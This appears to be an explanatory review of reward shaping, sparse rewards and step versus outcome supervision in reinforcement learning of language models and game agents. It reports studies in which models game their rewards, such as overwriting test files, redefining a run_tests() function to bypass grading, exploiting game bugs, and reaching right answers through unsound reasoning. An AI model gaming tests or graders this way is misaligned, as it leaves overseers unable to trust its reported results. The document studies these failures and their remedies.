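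The shaping may have made this loophole easier to find, though it did not create it. The shaping led the robot to the dirt, which it could hide in one action but had to cross the grid to get rid of. Osei did not train a robot without shaping for comparison, so this remains a guess.

The robot's behaviour did change when it was retrained with demonstrations of proper cleaning and a 2-point penalty for hiding dirt or still carrying it at the end. It then hid nothing and delivered two of the four patches. The penalty worked because it changed which behaviour scored best, but Osei could write it only because the loophole was already known.

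### Step scores for language models

Developers who train language models on maths problems can often use a verifier, a program that checks the final answer against a known solution. This gives only one result per response, so many developers also use a process reward model to score each step of the reasoning. These scores can reward extra steps, much as the bicycle's bonus rewarded motion. If each plausible step earns 1 point and a correct answer earns 1 more, a wrong answer after twelve plausible steps scores 12, while a correct answer after six scores 7.

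Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, looked for this problem in VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 responses to 5,750 questions, with every step labeled 1 or −1. They scored each response by adding up its step labels, plus a point if its answer was correct, and compared the scores of responses to the same question. Just over half of all responses were correct, but only 7.4% were correct and had the top score for their question, while 3.2% were wrong and had the top score. About three in ten of the top-scoring responses were therefore wrong.

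Their simplest correction subtracts the average step score of a response, $\bar{F}$, from each of its step scores:

$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}$$

If good steps score 1 and bad steps score −1, a response with nine good steps and three bad ones has an average of 0.5. Subtracting that average leaves 0.5 for each good step and −1.5 for each bad one, which adds up to zero. The scores still separate good steps from bad ones within a response, but a longer response gains no total reward from its extra steps, and the totals of two responses differ only if the verifier gives a point to one and not the other.

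Another correction, ADOPS (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping), adjusts step scores only when they could rank a wrong response above a correct one. It compares each response's total step score with a benchmark, the best total obtained from the same starting point. ADOPS raises a correct response's total to the benchmark if it is lower, and keeps a wrong response's total less than one point above the benchmark. Because the verifier gives the correct response an extra point, its total reward is always higher than the wrong response's.

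After either correction, every correct response in the dataset shared the top total for its question, and no wrong one did. Delta, an earlier method, left 13.5% of all responses both wrong and at the top, more than with no correction. With Delta, about 65% of responses shared a top total instead of 11%, and many of these ties included wrong answers. Forbes and colleagues rescored existing responses, so their figures show which of those responses score highest. A trained policy might not find the high-scoring wrong answers, or it might write worse ones than any in the dataset.

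These guarantees also depend on the verifier. If it accepts a lone "{" as a correct answer, "{" remains an optimal response under both corrections.

### Partial credit on hard problems

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of feedback differently. Its method, HERO, first uses the verifier to sort responses into correct and incorrect, then uses a reward model's graded scores only within each group. For example, a designer might scale the scores of rejected responses to between 0 and 0.2 and those of accepted responses to between 0.8 and 1. A polished wrong answer can then score higher than a clumsy wrong answer, but never higher than a correct one. HERO also gives more weight to challenging prompts, where the graded scores matter most. On several maths benchmarks, it did better than either the verifier or the reward model alone.

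Unlike potential-based shaping, using a reward model to score responses within the verifier's accepted and rejected groups changes which policy is optimal. Among accepted responses, the policy now does best by producing those that the reward model scores highest. Accepted responses still earn more reward than rejected ones, but this doesn't help when the verifier rejects every response to a prompt, because all the differences in reward then come from the reward model.

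Squeezing the scores into a narrow range may not limit their influence either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one response in a group of eight scores 0.01 and the rest score 0, its advantage is 2.47, the same as if it had scored 1. On a problem that the policy can't solve, a tiny bonus can therefore affect the update as much as a correct answer would. Without the division, the advantage is proportional to the bonus.

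The coding agent's 0.5 points for compiling are a bonus of this sort, as are the points many developers give for correctly formatted answers. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) analyses a reward that is highest for a correct answer, lower for a wrong answer in the right format, and lowest for anything else. The model will tend to exploit the format reward on problems where it rarely finds the right answer but can easily produce the right format.

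One remedy is to reward good steps only when the final result is correct. *Posterior-GRPO*, a method for training code-writing models listed in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), runs the code first and rewards the reasoning only if the code works. This removes the reward for reasoning that seems good but leads to broken code. However, the model also gets no reward for partial progress on problems it can't yet solve, and helping with those problems was the original reason for adding intermediate rewards.

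Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), at the research group Agentica and the company Together AI, gave no partial credit when they trained DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model, on about 24,000 programming problems. A solution earned 1 point if it passed every sampled test and nothing otherwise. For problems with many tests, they sampled the 15 most challenging. Bansal (2025), in *DeepCoder-14B*, writes that the developers avoided partial rewards because these could lead to reward hacking. VentureBeat gives two examples of behaviour the stricter rule is supposed to prevent: printing memorised answers to public tests, and handling simple edge cases without solving the problem.

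The way GRPO calculates advantages supports this worry. Suppose one program in a group of eight prints memorised answers that pass 3 of 15 tests, and the other seven pass none. With partial credit, it scores 0.2 and its advantage is again 2.47, so training pushes the policy towards memorised answers as strongly as it would towards a single working program. Under DeepCoder's rule, it scores 0 like the rest, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

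Training with all-or-nothing rewards raised DeepCoder's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from its starting model's 53.0% to 60.6%, so these rewards were clearly enough for learning. This result doesn't show that partial credit would have led to cheating, because that would require a direct comparison of the two kinds of reward. All-or-nothing rewards also don't prevent shortcuts that pass every test, such as overwriting the test files.

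DeepCoder could use such a strict rule partly because its starting model already solved about half of the benchmark's problems. Partial credit doesn't reliably help a policy that never succeeds, and it isn't the only option. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found that a denser reward for progress didn't help on a task their starting model could not solve at all. Training began to work when they mixed in easier versions of the task, which let the model earn its first rewards without any change to the reward criteria.

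## Does rare success push a policy towards cheating?

Sparse reward could make a policy either less or more likely to learn a loophole. If reward is rare, a shortcut has fewer chances to earn it, so the shortcut should spread slowly or not at all. But honest attempts go unrewarded too, so a shortcut that does earn reward stands out, and training pushes the policy harder towards it.

Which prediction holds depends on why reward is rare. Random spot checks reduce the rewards for honest repairs and shortcuts by the same proportion, whereas a very hard bug reduces only the rewards for honest repairs.

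GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If a behaviour appears and succeeds in a share $p$ of attempts, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one such success is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) adds up this chance over every group in a training run. In its experiments, the model had to learn to switch to a hammer at the right moment to open a chest. When the starting model rarely made the switch, each run either learned it everywhere or did not learn it at all.

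The same calculation applies to shortcuts. Suppose the coding agent trains for 400 steps on 16 bugs per step, makes 16 attempts at each bug, and overwrites the tests once in 10,000 attempts. About ten of the 6,400 groups would then contain a rewarded overwrite, even if overwrites didn't become more frequent during training. If the grader checked only one group in ten, about one group would contain a rewarded overwrite, and the shortcut might never become common.

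The second prediction is about what happens within those ten groups. In each group, GRPO reinforces the overwriting attempt more strongly when fewer of the other 15 attempts pass.

### Easier problems, less cheating

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, varied how often honest attempts succeed. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model that had not been fine-tuned to cheat, on programming problems with the same rewards as the coding agent's. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would check the solution. If the model's response defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real tests.

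The hard and easy sets each had 992 problems. The untrained model solved 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy set. Wong and colleagues did ten runs of 400 GRPO steps on each set, with the problems in a different order each time. They counted a run as hacking if cheating responses came to outnumber correct ones, or if correct responses fell below half their starting rate.

Without any safeguard, all ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. On average, hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy set. Even among runs that hacked, the share of problems the policy could solve afterwards was about 4 percentage points higher after training on the easy set than on the hard set.

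The four clean runs might have stopped too early to show hacking, so Wong and colleagues continued all the easy runs to 800 steps. Hacking rates barely changed, which suggests that easier problems prevented some hacking as well as delaying it. But each set had only ten runs, and the difference between ten hacking runs and six has a p-value of about 0.09 on Fisher's exact test. The evidence for the delay is stronger, with a reported p-value below 0.001.

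The result fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that planted shortcuts spread only on hard problems. If three of the other 15 attempts in a group pass, as expected at a success rate of 20%, an overwriting attempt has an advantage of 1.68, compared with 0.97 when seven pass. The advantage is even higher on problems that the model never solves.

Difficulty may also make a model more likely to try cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, and most of the models cheated more as the games got harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared standard tasks with harder versions that had the same loopholes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks but did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones, where an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. These models were not being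 trained during the tests, so the figures show only how a policy might behave at the start of training. The easy problems in Wong and colleagues' experiment could have reduced the number of cheating attempts, the advantage of each one, or both.

Harder problems don't always lead to more cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on two sets of programming problems, the models cheated less on the harder set, probably because those problems were also harder to cheat on. That explanation wouldn't apply to a cheat like redefining run_tests(), which takes the same few lines whatever the problem is.

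It also works on every problem, which probably helped it spread. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains that when a policy also uses a shortcut on prompts where the grader rejects it, the rejected answers score below the baseline, which makes the shortcut less likely on all prompts. A shortcut that works on only a few problems can therefore disappear even if it always succeeds on those few. The results for run_tests() may not apply to such shortcuts.

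In two of the models Khalifa and colleagues trained, cheating rose sharply just as honest performance levelled off, as one would expect if cheating spreads once a model stops improving honestly. In two others, cheating rose sharply as honest performance fell. This is harder to interpret, because the cheating could itself have displaced honest work.

Frequent success can also push a policy towards cheating if it comes from the wrong behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes reward hacking by language models in simple grid-based environments as a failure of exploration. The models could already earn reward in a way their designers didn't want, and they settled on it before they found the safe policy.

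### Partial credit for hard problems

Designers who can't make the problems easier could instead reward partial success. Wong and colleagues also tested this, replacing the 3 points for passing every test with 3 points times the fraction of tests passed. Hacking became dominant slightly later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and by the end of training the hacking rates were almost the same.

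Cheating first appeared no later with partial credit than with all-or-nothing rewards, but it then took longer to become dominant. The first 50 cheating responses also had a lower average advantage with partial credit. Wong and colleagues think this is because partial credit raises the average reward.

In GRPO, partial credit weakens the push towards cheating only when some honest attempts get further than others. This is because an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that 15 honest attempts at a bug all fail and a sixteenth overwrites the tests. Under all-or-nothing rewards, the overwriting attempt has an advantage of 3.75. If the designer adds partial credit, and five of the honest attempts pass no tests, five pass a third and five pass two thirds, that advantage falls to 1.96. But if all 15 pass exactly half of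 the tests, the advantage is 3.75 again, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap between the overwriting attempt's reward and the average.

Overwriting the tests earns the highest score with or without partial credit, which may be why the final hacking rates were so similar. The experiment doesn't show whether DeepCoder's developers were right to avoid partial credit. They were worried about programs that pass a few tests with memorised answers, but Wong and colleagues counted only responses that overwrote the tests.

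In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents learned to choose tools from superficial cues in the prompt instead of working out whether they needed them. Adding a reward based on a language model's judgement of whether the tool was necessary eliminated this shortcut without hurting performance. This made the reward denser, but it also changed what training rewarded.

### What reward density leaves out

In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define reward density as the share of all possible moves in an environment that earn more than the usual reward, which is typically zero. They built a small map with 101 possible moves. Three of these led to the goal and earned a reward, so the density was 2.97%. Blocking four of the unrewarded moves raised the density to 3.09%, but an agent moving at random reached the goal less often because the blocked moves had helped it get there.

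They also trained teams of agents to cross a grid in which some agents had to block laser beams so that others could get past. Crossing a beam was necessary but earned no reward, which they call zero-incentive dynamics. Two methods designed to identify useful subgoals did no better than a simpler method that doesn't try to identify them.

On a smaller map, Molinghen and Lenaerts added a potential-based reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam, and the agents learned a good policy much faster. They then delayed this reward by one to four steps. The reward was just as dense, but longer delays led to worse policies.

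For the coding agent, then, counting rewards won't show how much easier it is to find a shortcut than an honest repair. An honest repair may involve finding the right file, reproducing the bug and understanding its cause, and none of these steps is rewarded. Overwriting the tests takes one command. If the grader gives a score only at the end, both approaches have equally sparse rewards, but the agent is much more likely to stumble on overwriting the tests.

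Rewards of equal density can also have very different effects. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find an invisible path by trial and error and remember it. With a reward only for reaching the end, one of their networks succeeded 16% of the time. Adding a reward for progress along the path raised this to 75%. Replacing the progress reward with an equally dense reward for returning to squares the agent already knew lowered success to 7%.

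### Paying for novelty

Another response to rare success is to reward exploration with a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations that the agent has seldom seen or can't yet predict. When Malegaonkar and colleagues subtracted 1/128 of a point for every step off the invisible path, all their agents stopped succeeding, even though the best policy was the same as before. With a novelty bonus, the network that had succeeded 16% of the time without the penalty succeeded 55% of the time despite the penalty.

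Much of the early work on these bonuses used Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player may need hundreds of precise actions to get from one reward to the next. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with a bonus for rarely visited situations reached 15 rooms of the game in 50 million frames, compared with two for an agent without it.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, based their bonus on prediction errors:

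$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$$

Here $\phi(x_{t+1})$ is a summary of what the agent sees next, and $p$ is the probability that a prediction network assigned to that summary, based on what the agent saw before and what it did. The agent gets a large bonus when the result is surprising, meaning that $p$ was low. In a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end, agents without the bonus never found the goal, while agents with it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

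However, the bonus is a proxy reward too, and it has a loophole known as the noisy-TV problem. As an agent explores an ordinary corridor, its predictions improve and the bonus shrinks towards zero. Suppose the agent then finds a television that shows one of 20 channels at random each time the agent switches it. Even a perfect predictor can give each channel a probability of only 1/20, so the bonus stays at about 3 per switch.

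A television like this drastically slowed learning in Burda and colleagues' maze, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. Later research has not fully solved the problem. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a newer kind of novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent trained to reach goals with no novelty bonus. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding agents for improving their predictions instead of for prediction errors, since an agent can't get better at predicting pure noise.

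For language models, the equivalent of the television is nonsense. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text when the bonus treats improbable words as new. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found that a bonus on all responses made training unstable because the model could earn more by "generating novel garbage". They therefore paid it only for correct answers. Leaving out a penalty for overlong responses, their reward is

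$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{novelty}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus, and the last factor is 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, however novel the wrong one is. *ExTra* (2026) uses the same restriction, while *CDE* (2025) limits the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward.

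In practice, "correct" means that the verifier accepted the answer, which is fairly safe on maths problems with known answers. But if the coding agent had such a bonus, the first attempts to overwrite the tests would earn full marks plus extra for being unusual. They would score higher than a routine honest repair, so training would reinforce the shortcut until it was no longer unusual.

Punjwani and Goldblum also found that adding the bonus directly to a model's reward damaged its general knowledge. They avoided this by giving the bonus to a separate explorer model and fine-tuning a student model on the explorer's shortest correct solution to each problem. They then trained the student with the ordinary reward, and it did better on maths benchmarks than a model trained the usual way with the same amount of computation. If the verifier is flawed, choosing the shortest solution could favour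 shortcuts, which tend to be short. Khalifa and colleagues found in experiments that a small share of cheating examples can be enough to make a model start cheating during later training.

### Flaws that only good explorers reach

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used competition instead of a bonus to get agents to explore. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned 1 point at each step when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. Neither team earned points for touching objects.

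After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers took another 75 million to learn to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million episodes later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But at 380 million episodes, the seekers began using the locked ramps to climb onto boxes and ride them to the shelter.

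Seekers could ride a box because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, even while holding the box they stood on. The flaw existed from the first episode, but the seekers had little need for it until the hiders moved the ramps out of reach. A run of 300 million episodes would have shown no box riding. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders leave the play area behind a shield of boxes, and other agents exploit errors in the simulated physics.

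Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, had a similar experience with Montezuma's Revenge. Their algorithm stores the situations it has reached, goes back to a promising one and tries random actions from there. It completed the first level in 57 of 100 runs. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring attempt used a little-known bug that let the player stay in the level's final room, where gems worth 1,000 points kept appearing. The researchers had to remove these attempts before training a policy on the rest.

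Standard algorithms without a novelty bonus had scored 2,500 points or less and failed to complete the first level, so they could not exploit a bug in its last room. Sparse reward kept them from finding the loophole only because it kept them from playing the game well. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, describes a trained policy that learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, because losing a life carried no penalty.

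In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) used a more efficient search on the same game, Montezuma's Revenge, and found another bug. Nobody had documented it before, although researchers had been using the game to test exploration for about ten years. If the player jumps from a rope onto a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key eventually reappears in the first room, so the player can repeat this forever without leaving the level. They wrote a detector that recognised the room and the jump, and had the search abandon any attempt that earned points this way.

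## Does supervising each step prevent right answers from wrong reasoning?

Mhammedi and Cohan's detector worked because it checked how the agent earned its points, which the game's score does not record. Process supervision similarly checks each step of a solution. Outcome supervision checks only the final answer, so a solution with faulty steps still earns full reward if its answer is right.

Suppose someone buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs, breaks 4 eggs, and wants to know how many cartons of 8 the rest will fill. The sound solution is 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 4 = 32, and 32 ÷ 8 = 4. A lucky solution is 3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 4 = 32, and 32 ÷ 8 = 4. Its first mistake adds two eggs and its second removes them. An unlucky solution gets the first two steps right but ends with 32 ÷ 8 = 5.

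| Solution | Outcome supervision: 1 point for the right answer | Process supervision: 1 point per correct step | Process supervision: 1 point per step before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Lucky | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unlucky | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Outcome supervision can't distinguish the lucky solution from the sound one, and it ranks both above the unlucky one. Either kind of process supervision ranks the lucky solution last. Outcome supervision is good enough for a designer who only needs the number of cartons, but on the next problem the errors from the same bad habits probably won't cancel out.

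### When flawed reasoning pays

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined right answers from a small model trained with outcome rewards and sorted the flaws in its reasoning into six kinds. The most common, found in 34 of 131 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. Another was relying on a numerical coincidence, such as canceling the sixes in 16/64 to get the correct answer, 1/4. In 21 cases, the solution stated the right result after steps that didn't lead to it, a jump they call a Miracle Step.

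Some Miracle Steps probably come from memory. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning, its top 64 candidate answers included the right one for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. Larger models also reached right answers through unsound reasoning. On 32 questions chosen because the small model had answered them correctly only through flawed reasoning, the reasoning was unsound for 4 of the 29 right answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 12 of the 25 from o4-mini.

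Outcome training can still favour sound reasoning on average, simply because sound reasoning works more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this for a simplified version of GRPO. Suppose a share $p$ of solutions is sound, and that sound solutions reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed ones with a lower probability $\beta$. In a large group, the average advantages are

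$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the policy gets 42% of its answers right and $\sigma$ is about 0.49. Sound solutions then have an average advantage of 0.97 and flawed ones −0.24, although the grader never reads the reasoning.

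However, this groups all flawed reasoning together. A rare trick that works 80% of the time has an average advantage of (0.8 − 0.42) / 0.49, or about 0.77, so training reinforces it. As with shortcuts that fool a judge, training starts to discourage the trick once the policy's overall success rate rises above the trick's 80%, but it never penalises a trick that always works on the training problems, such as recalling a memorised answer.

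Wen and colleagues also compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after outcome training, using another language model to check the reasoning. For every number of attempts they allowed, up to 1,024, the trained model was more likely to produce at least one solution with both a right answer and sound reasoning. So outcome training can improve reasoning in general while leaving particular bad habits.

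### Step supervision on school maths

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of step supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with whole-number answers. For the outcome-based version, they gave the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, fine-tuned it on those with the right final answer, and repeated this. For the process-based version, they fine-tuned the model to imitate full solutions written by people. They also applied the outcome-based method to a model already trained on the human solutions.

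At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer. Human annotators then checked 200 solutions per model that had reached the right final answer, looking for wrong steps.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process-based | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Process-based, then outcome-based | 20.2% | 12.1% |

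The first two models were almost equally accurate, but flawed reasoning was much more common in the outcome-based one. The size of this difference is uncertain. If both annotators had to agree that a step was wrong, the rate was 7.9% for the outcome-based model and 4.8% for the other. If one annotator was enough, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%. Some errors were fairly harmless. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a man who uses 6 face masks a day needs 12 for two days, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

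The two methods also differed in more than the detail of their feedback, since the process-based model learned by imitating people while the outcome-based model learned from its own attempts. The last row of the table better shows the effect of outcome rewards. In a model that already reasoned fairly well, they increased the rate of flawed reasoning only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. Much of the gap between the first two models may therefore come from the solutions they started with.

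Uesato and colleagues trained two scorers to choose among the 96 solutions, one on human labels for individual steps and the other only on whether each solution ended in the right answer. When the scorers ranked the process-based model's solutions, the share of right answers that contained wrong steps fell to 3.5% with the step-trained scorer and 4.4% with the outcome-trained one, so the step labels added little. The outcome-trained scorer's predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that it learned to check steps because recognising a correct step is easier than working out the final answer.

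They warn that maths is a favourable case, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Elsewhere, bad behaviour may itself produce the good result. When the coding agent overwrites the tests, every command runs correctly and brings it closer to a passing score. Supervising each step helps only if the supervisor knows that editing the tests is forbidden, or can see why it is a bad idea.

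### Choosing among many solutions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger comparison, using harder maths problems and models fine-tuned from GPT-4. The team collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Labellers usually stopped at the first mistake, so their labels showed where a wrong solution failed, whereas an outcome label shows only that it failed.

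The step-trained scorer estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 98% give a score of 82%, and lowering one of them to 20% reduces the score to 17%. Multiplying also slightly penalises long solutions, whereas adding up step scores would reward padding.

For each of 500 test problems, a fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions and each scorer picked one. The step-trained scorer picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, and its lead over the outcome-trained scorer grew with the number of solutions. On questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the step-trained scorer got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

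The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They used the large step-trained scorer in place of human labellers. Small scorers did best when trained on step labels, less well with a single label for whether every step was correct, and worst with a label for whether the final answer was correct. Checking only the final answer therefore accepts solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and it also doesn't show where incorrect solutions went wrong.

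These results don't measure how often the chosen solutions contained wrong reasoning, because Lightman and colleagues graded them by their final answers. The step-trained scorer could also miss mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves one back. The scorer accepted a solution that didn't account for Bob having two balls of the colour he received, and therefore gave 1/6 instead of 1/3 as the probability that the bags end up the same.

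Lightman and colleagues also did not train a policy against the scorer, which would have put much more pressure on it than choosing among samples. Picking the best of 1,860 solutions makes any particular solution at most 1,860 times as likely, so if only one solution in a billion fools the scorer, it will almost never turn up. Training has no such limit, because each reward makes similar solutions more common in later batches. Even without training a policy, the outcome-trained scorer did slightly worse on the easiest problems as the number of samples grew, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong solution that fools it.

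### What a policy can learn from outcomes alone

Step labels carry more information than a single score, so one might expect some strategies to be learnable only with step feedback. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this is not so under certain conditions. They start from a set of recorded attempts, each with only a total reward $R$, and look for the step rewards that best explain the totals:

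$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{attempts}} \Bigl(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\Bigr)^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $r(s_h, a_h)$ is the estimated reward for taking action $a_h$ in situation $s_h$. An ordinary learning method can then use the estimates as if they were real step feedback. For any policy, the error in its estimated return is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

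where $N$ is the number of attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $C$ measures how well the attempts cover what the policy would do. Twice as many steps require eight times as many attempts for the same accuracy. That is expensive, but it is polynomial growth, and an exponential cost would be far worse.

An estimate that is 2 too high at one step and 2 too low at the next still gives the right total, like the two mistakes about the eggs. The proof works because many attempts reach the same situation by different routes. If the errors before that point varied between routes, the errors after it couldn't cancel all of them. So errors that cancel in the recorded attempts also nearly cancel for other policies that pass through the same situations.

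This requires good coverage, which means the recorded attempts must include, often enough, every action the new policy would take in every situation it would reach. That is a strong condition for language models. If the situation is all the text written so far, then once two solutions differ, they never reach the same situation again, so the attempts have to cover whole solutions. A policy that is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 steps is about a million times as likely to write all 20.

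The theorem also assumes that the true step rewards are among the candidates and add up to the outcome reward. In the egg problem they don't add up to it, because the outcome grader scores the lucky solution as high as the sound one, while the step labels score it lower. A learner therefore can't infer from any number of final scores that the designer dislikes lucky solutions. Jia and colleagues compare two ways of delivering the same reward, but step supervision prevents right answers from wrong reasoning only when it also applies a different standard from the outcome grader's.

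A later doctoral thesis, Guo's *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), might seem to contradict their result. According to Guo, learning to verify solutions of $n$ steps takes about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, provided that different models can reach the same answers through different steps. For 20 steps, the factor is 6.7. For typical solutions to the kind of maths problems Lightman and colleagues used, Guo predicted 5.4 and measured 4.8.

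The two results are compatible because Jia and colleagues ignore factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps, and $n/\ln n$ grows more slowly than $n$. Jia and colleagues also study learning a policy, whereas Guo studies learning a verifier. The measurement is probably better evidence than the theorem, since Guo's two error bounds guarantee only a gap much smaller than $n/\ln n$.

A more serious exception arises when the agent has to collect its own attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that outcome rewards are still enough if coverage is good. But it also constructs a two-step problem where, with outcome rewards alone, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with $d$, the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, it grows only with about the square of $d$. In such a problem, withholding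 step feedback could make a good strategy impractical to find, and presumably a bad one too.

Overwriting the tests differs from that problem because a single command is enough, and it works every time. Without step feedback, the coding agent needs more attempts to separate that command from the irrelevant ones around it, but it can still learn the shortcut. Losing step feedback may slow the learning of an honest repair more. If Guo's ratio applied to policies, the loss would multiply the number of attempts needed by about 11 for a 40-command repair and by about 3 for a 5-command shortcut.

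### Learning to check steps without step labels

Uesato and colleagues trained scorers on outcomes, and the scorers happened to learn to check steps too. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) tried to produce this effect deliberately in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their model reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then judges whether the whole solution is correct. It earns 1 point if the final verdict is right and nothing for the step labels.

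ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. After training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on this benchmark rose from 60.3 to 85.2. It did better than much larger scorers trained on step labels.

Fan and colleagues explain the result with an inequality:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

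The left side is the information that the written reasoning $Z$ contains about which steps are correct, $Y$, beyond what the model has already extracted from the input, $R$. The first term on the right is how uncertain the correct verdict $D$ is before the model reasons. The second depends on $P_e$, the rate of wrong verdicts, and the third is how uncertain $D$ would remain if the model knew which steps were correct.

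For example, suppose the verdict starts with 0.9 bits of uncertainty and the model is wrong 10% of the time, which makes the second term 0.47 bits. If knowing the steps leaves only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. But if wrong steps often lead to right answers, the last term might be 0.5 bits, which makes the right side negative, and the inequality then guarantees nothing. The method is therefore least reliable where such lucky solutions are common.

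The experiments support several of these limits. On tasks for agents that use tools, where an attempt can fail without any one step being clearly wrong, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. A weaker starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at judging whole solutions, but its step checking improved briefly and then got worse. Fan and colleagues think it had found a shortcut for judging whole solutions. Training also barely improved step checking when the model had to give its labels without reasoning first. The inequality suggests another exception, for solutions whose correctness the model can guess from superficial features.

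These findings concern models that judge solutions, but models that write solutions have less incentive to attend to each step. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 reasoning tasks with outcome rewards only. To test whether the model used its written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at different points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. On 19 tasks, this effect weakened during training. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to work out the answer, with and without seeing the question. On 17 tasks, its two answers agreed less often after training, which suggests that the reasoning had become less complete.

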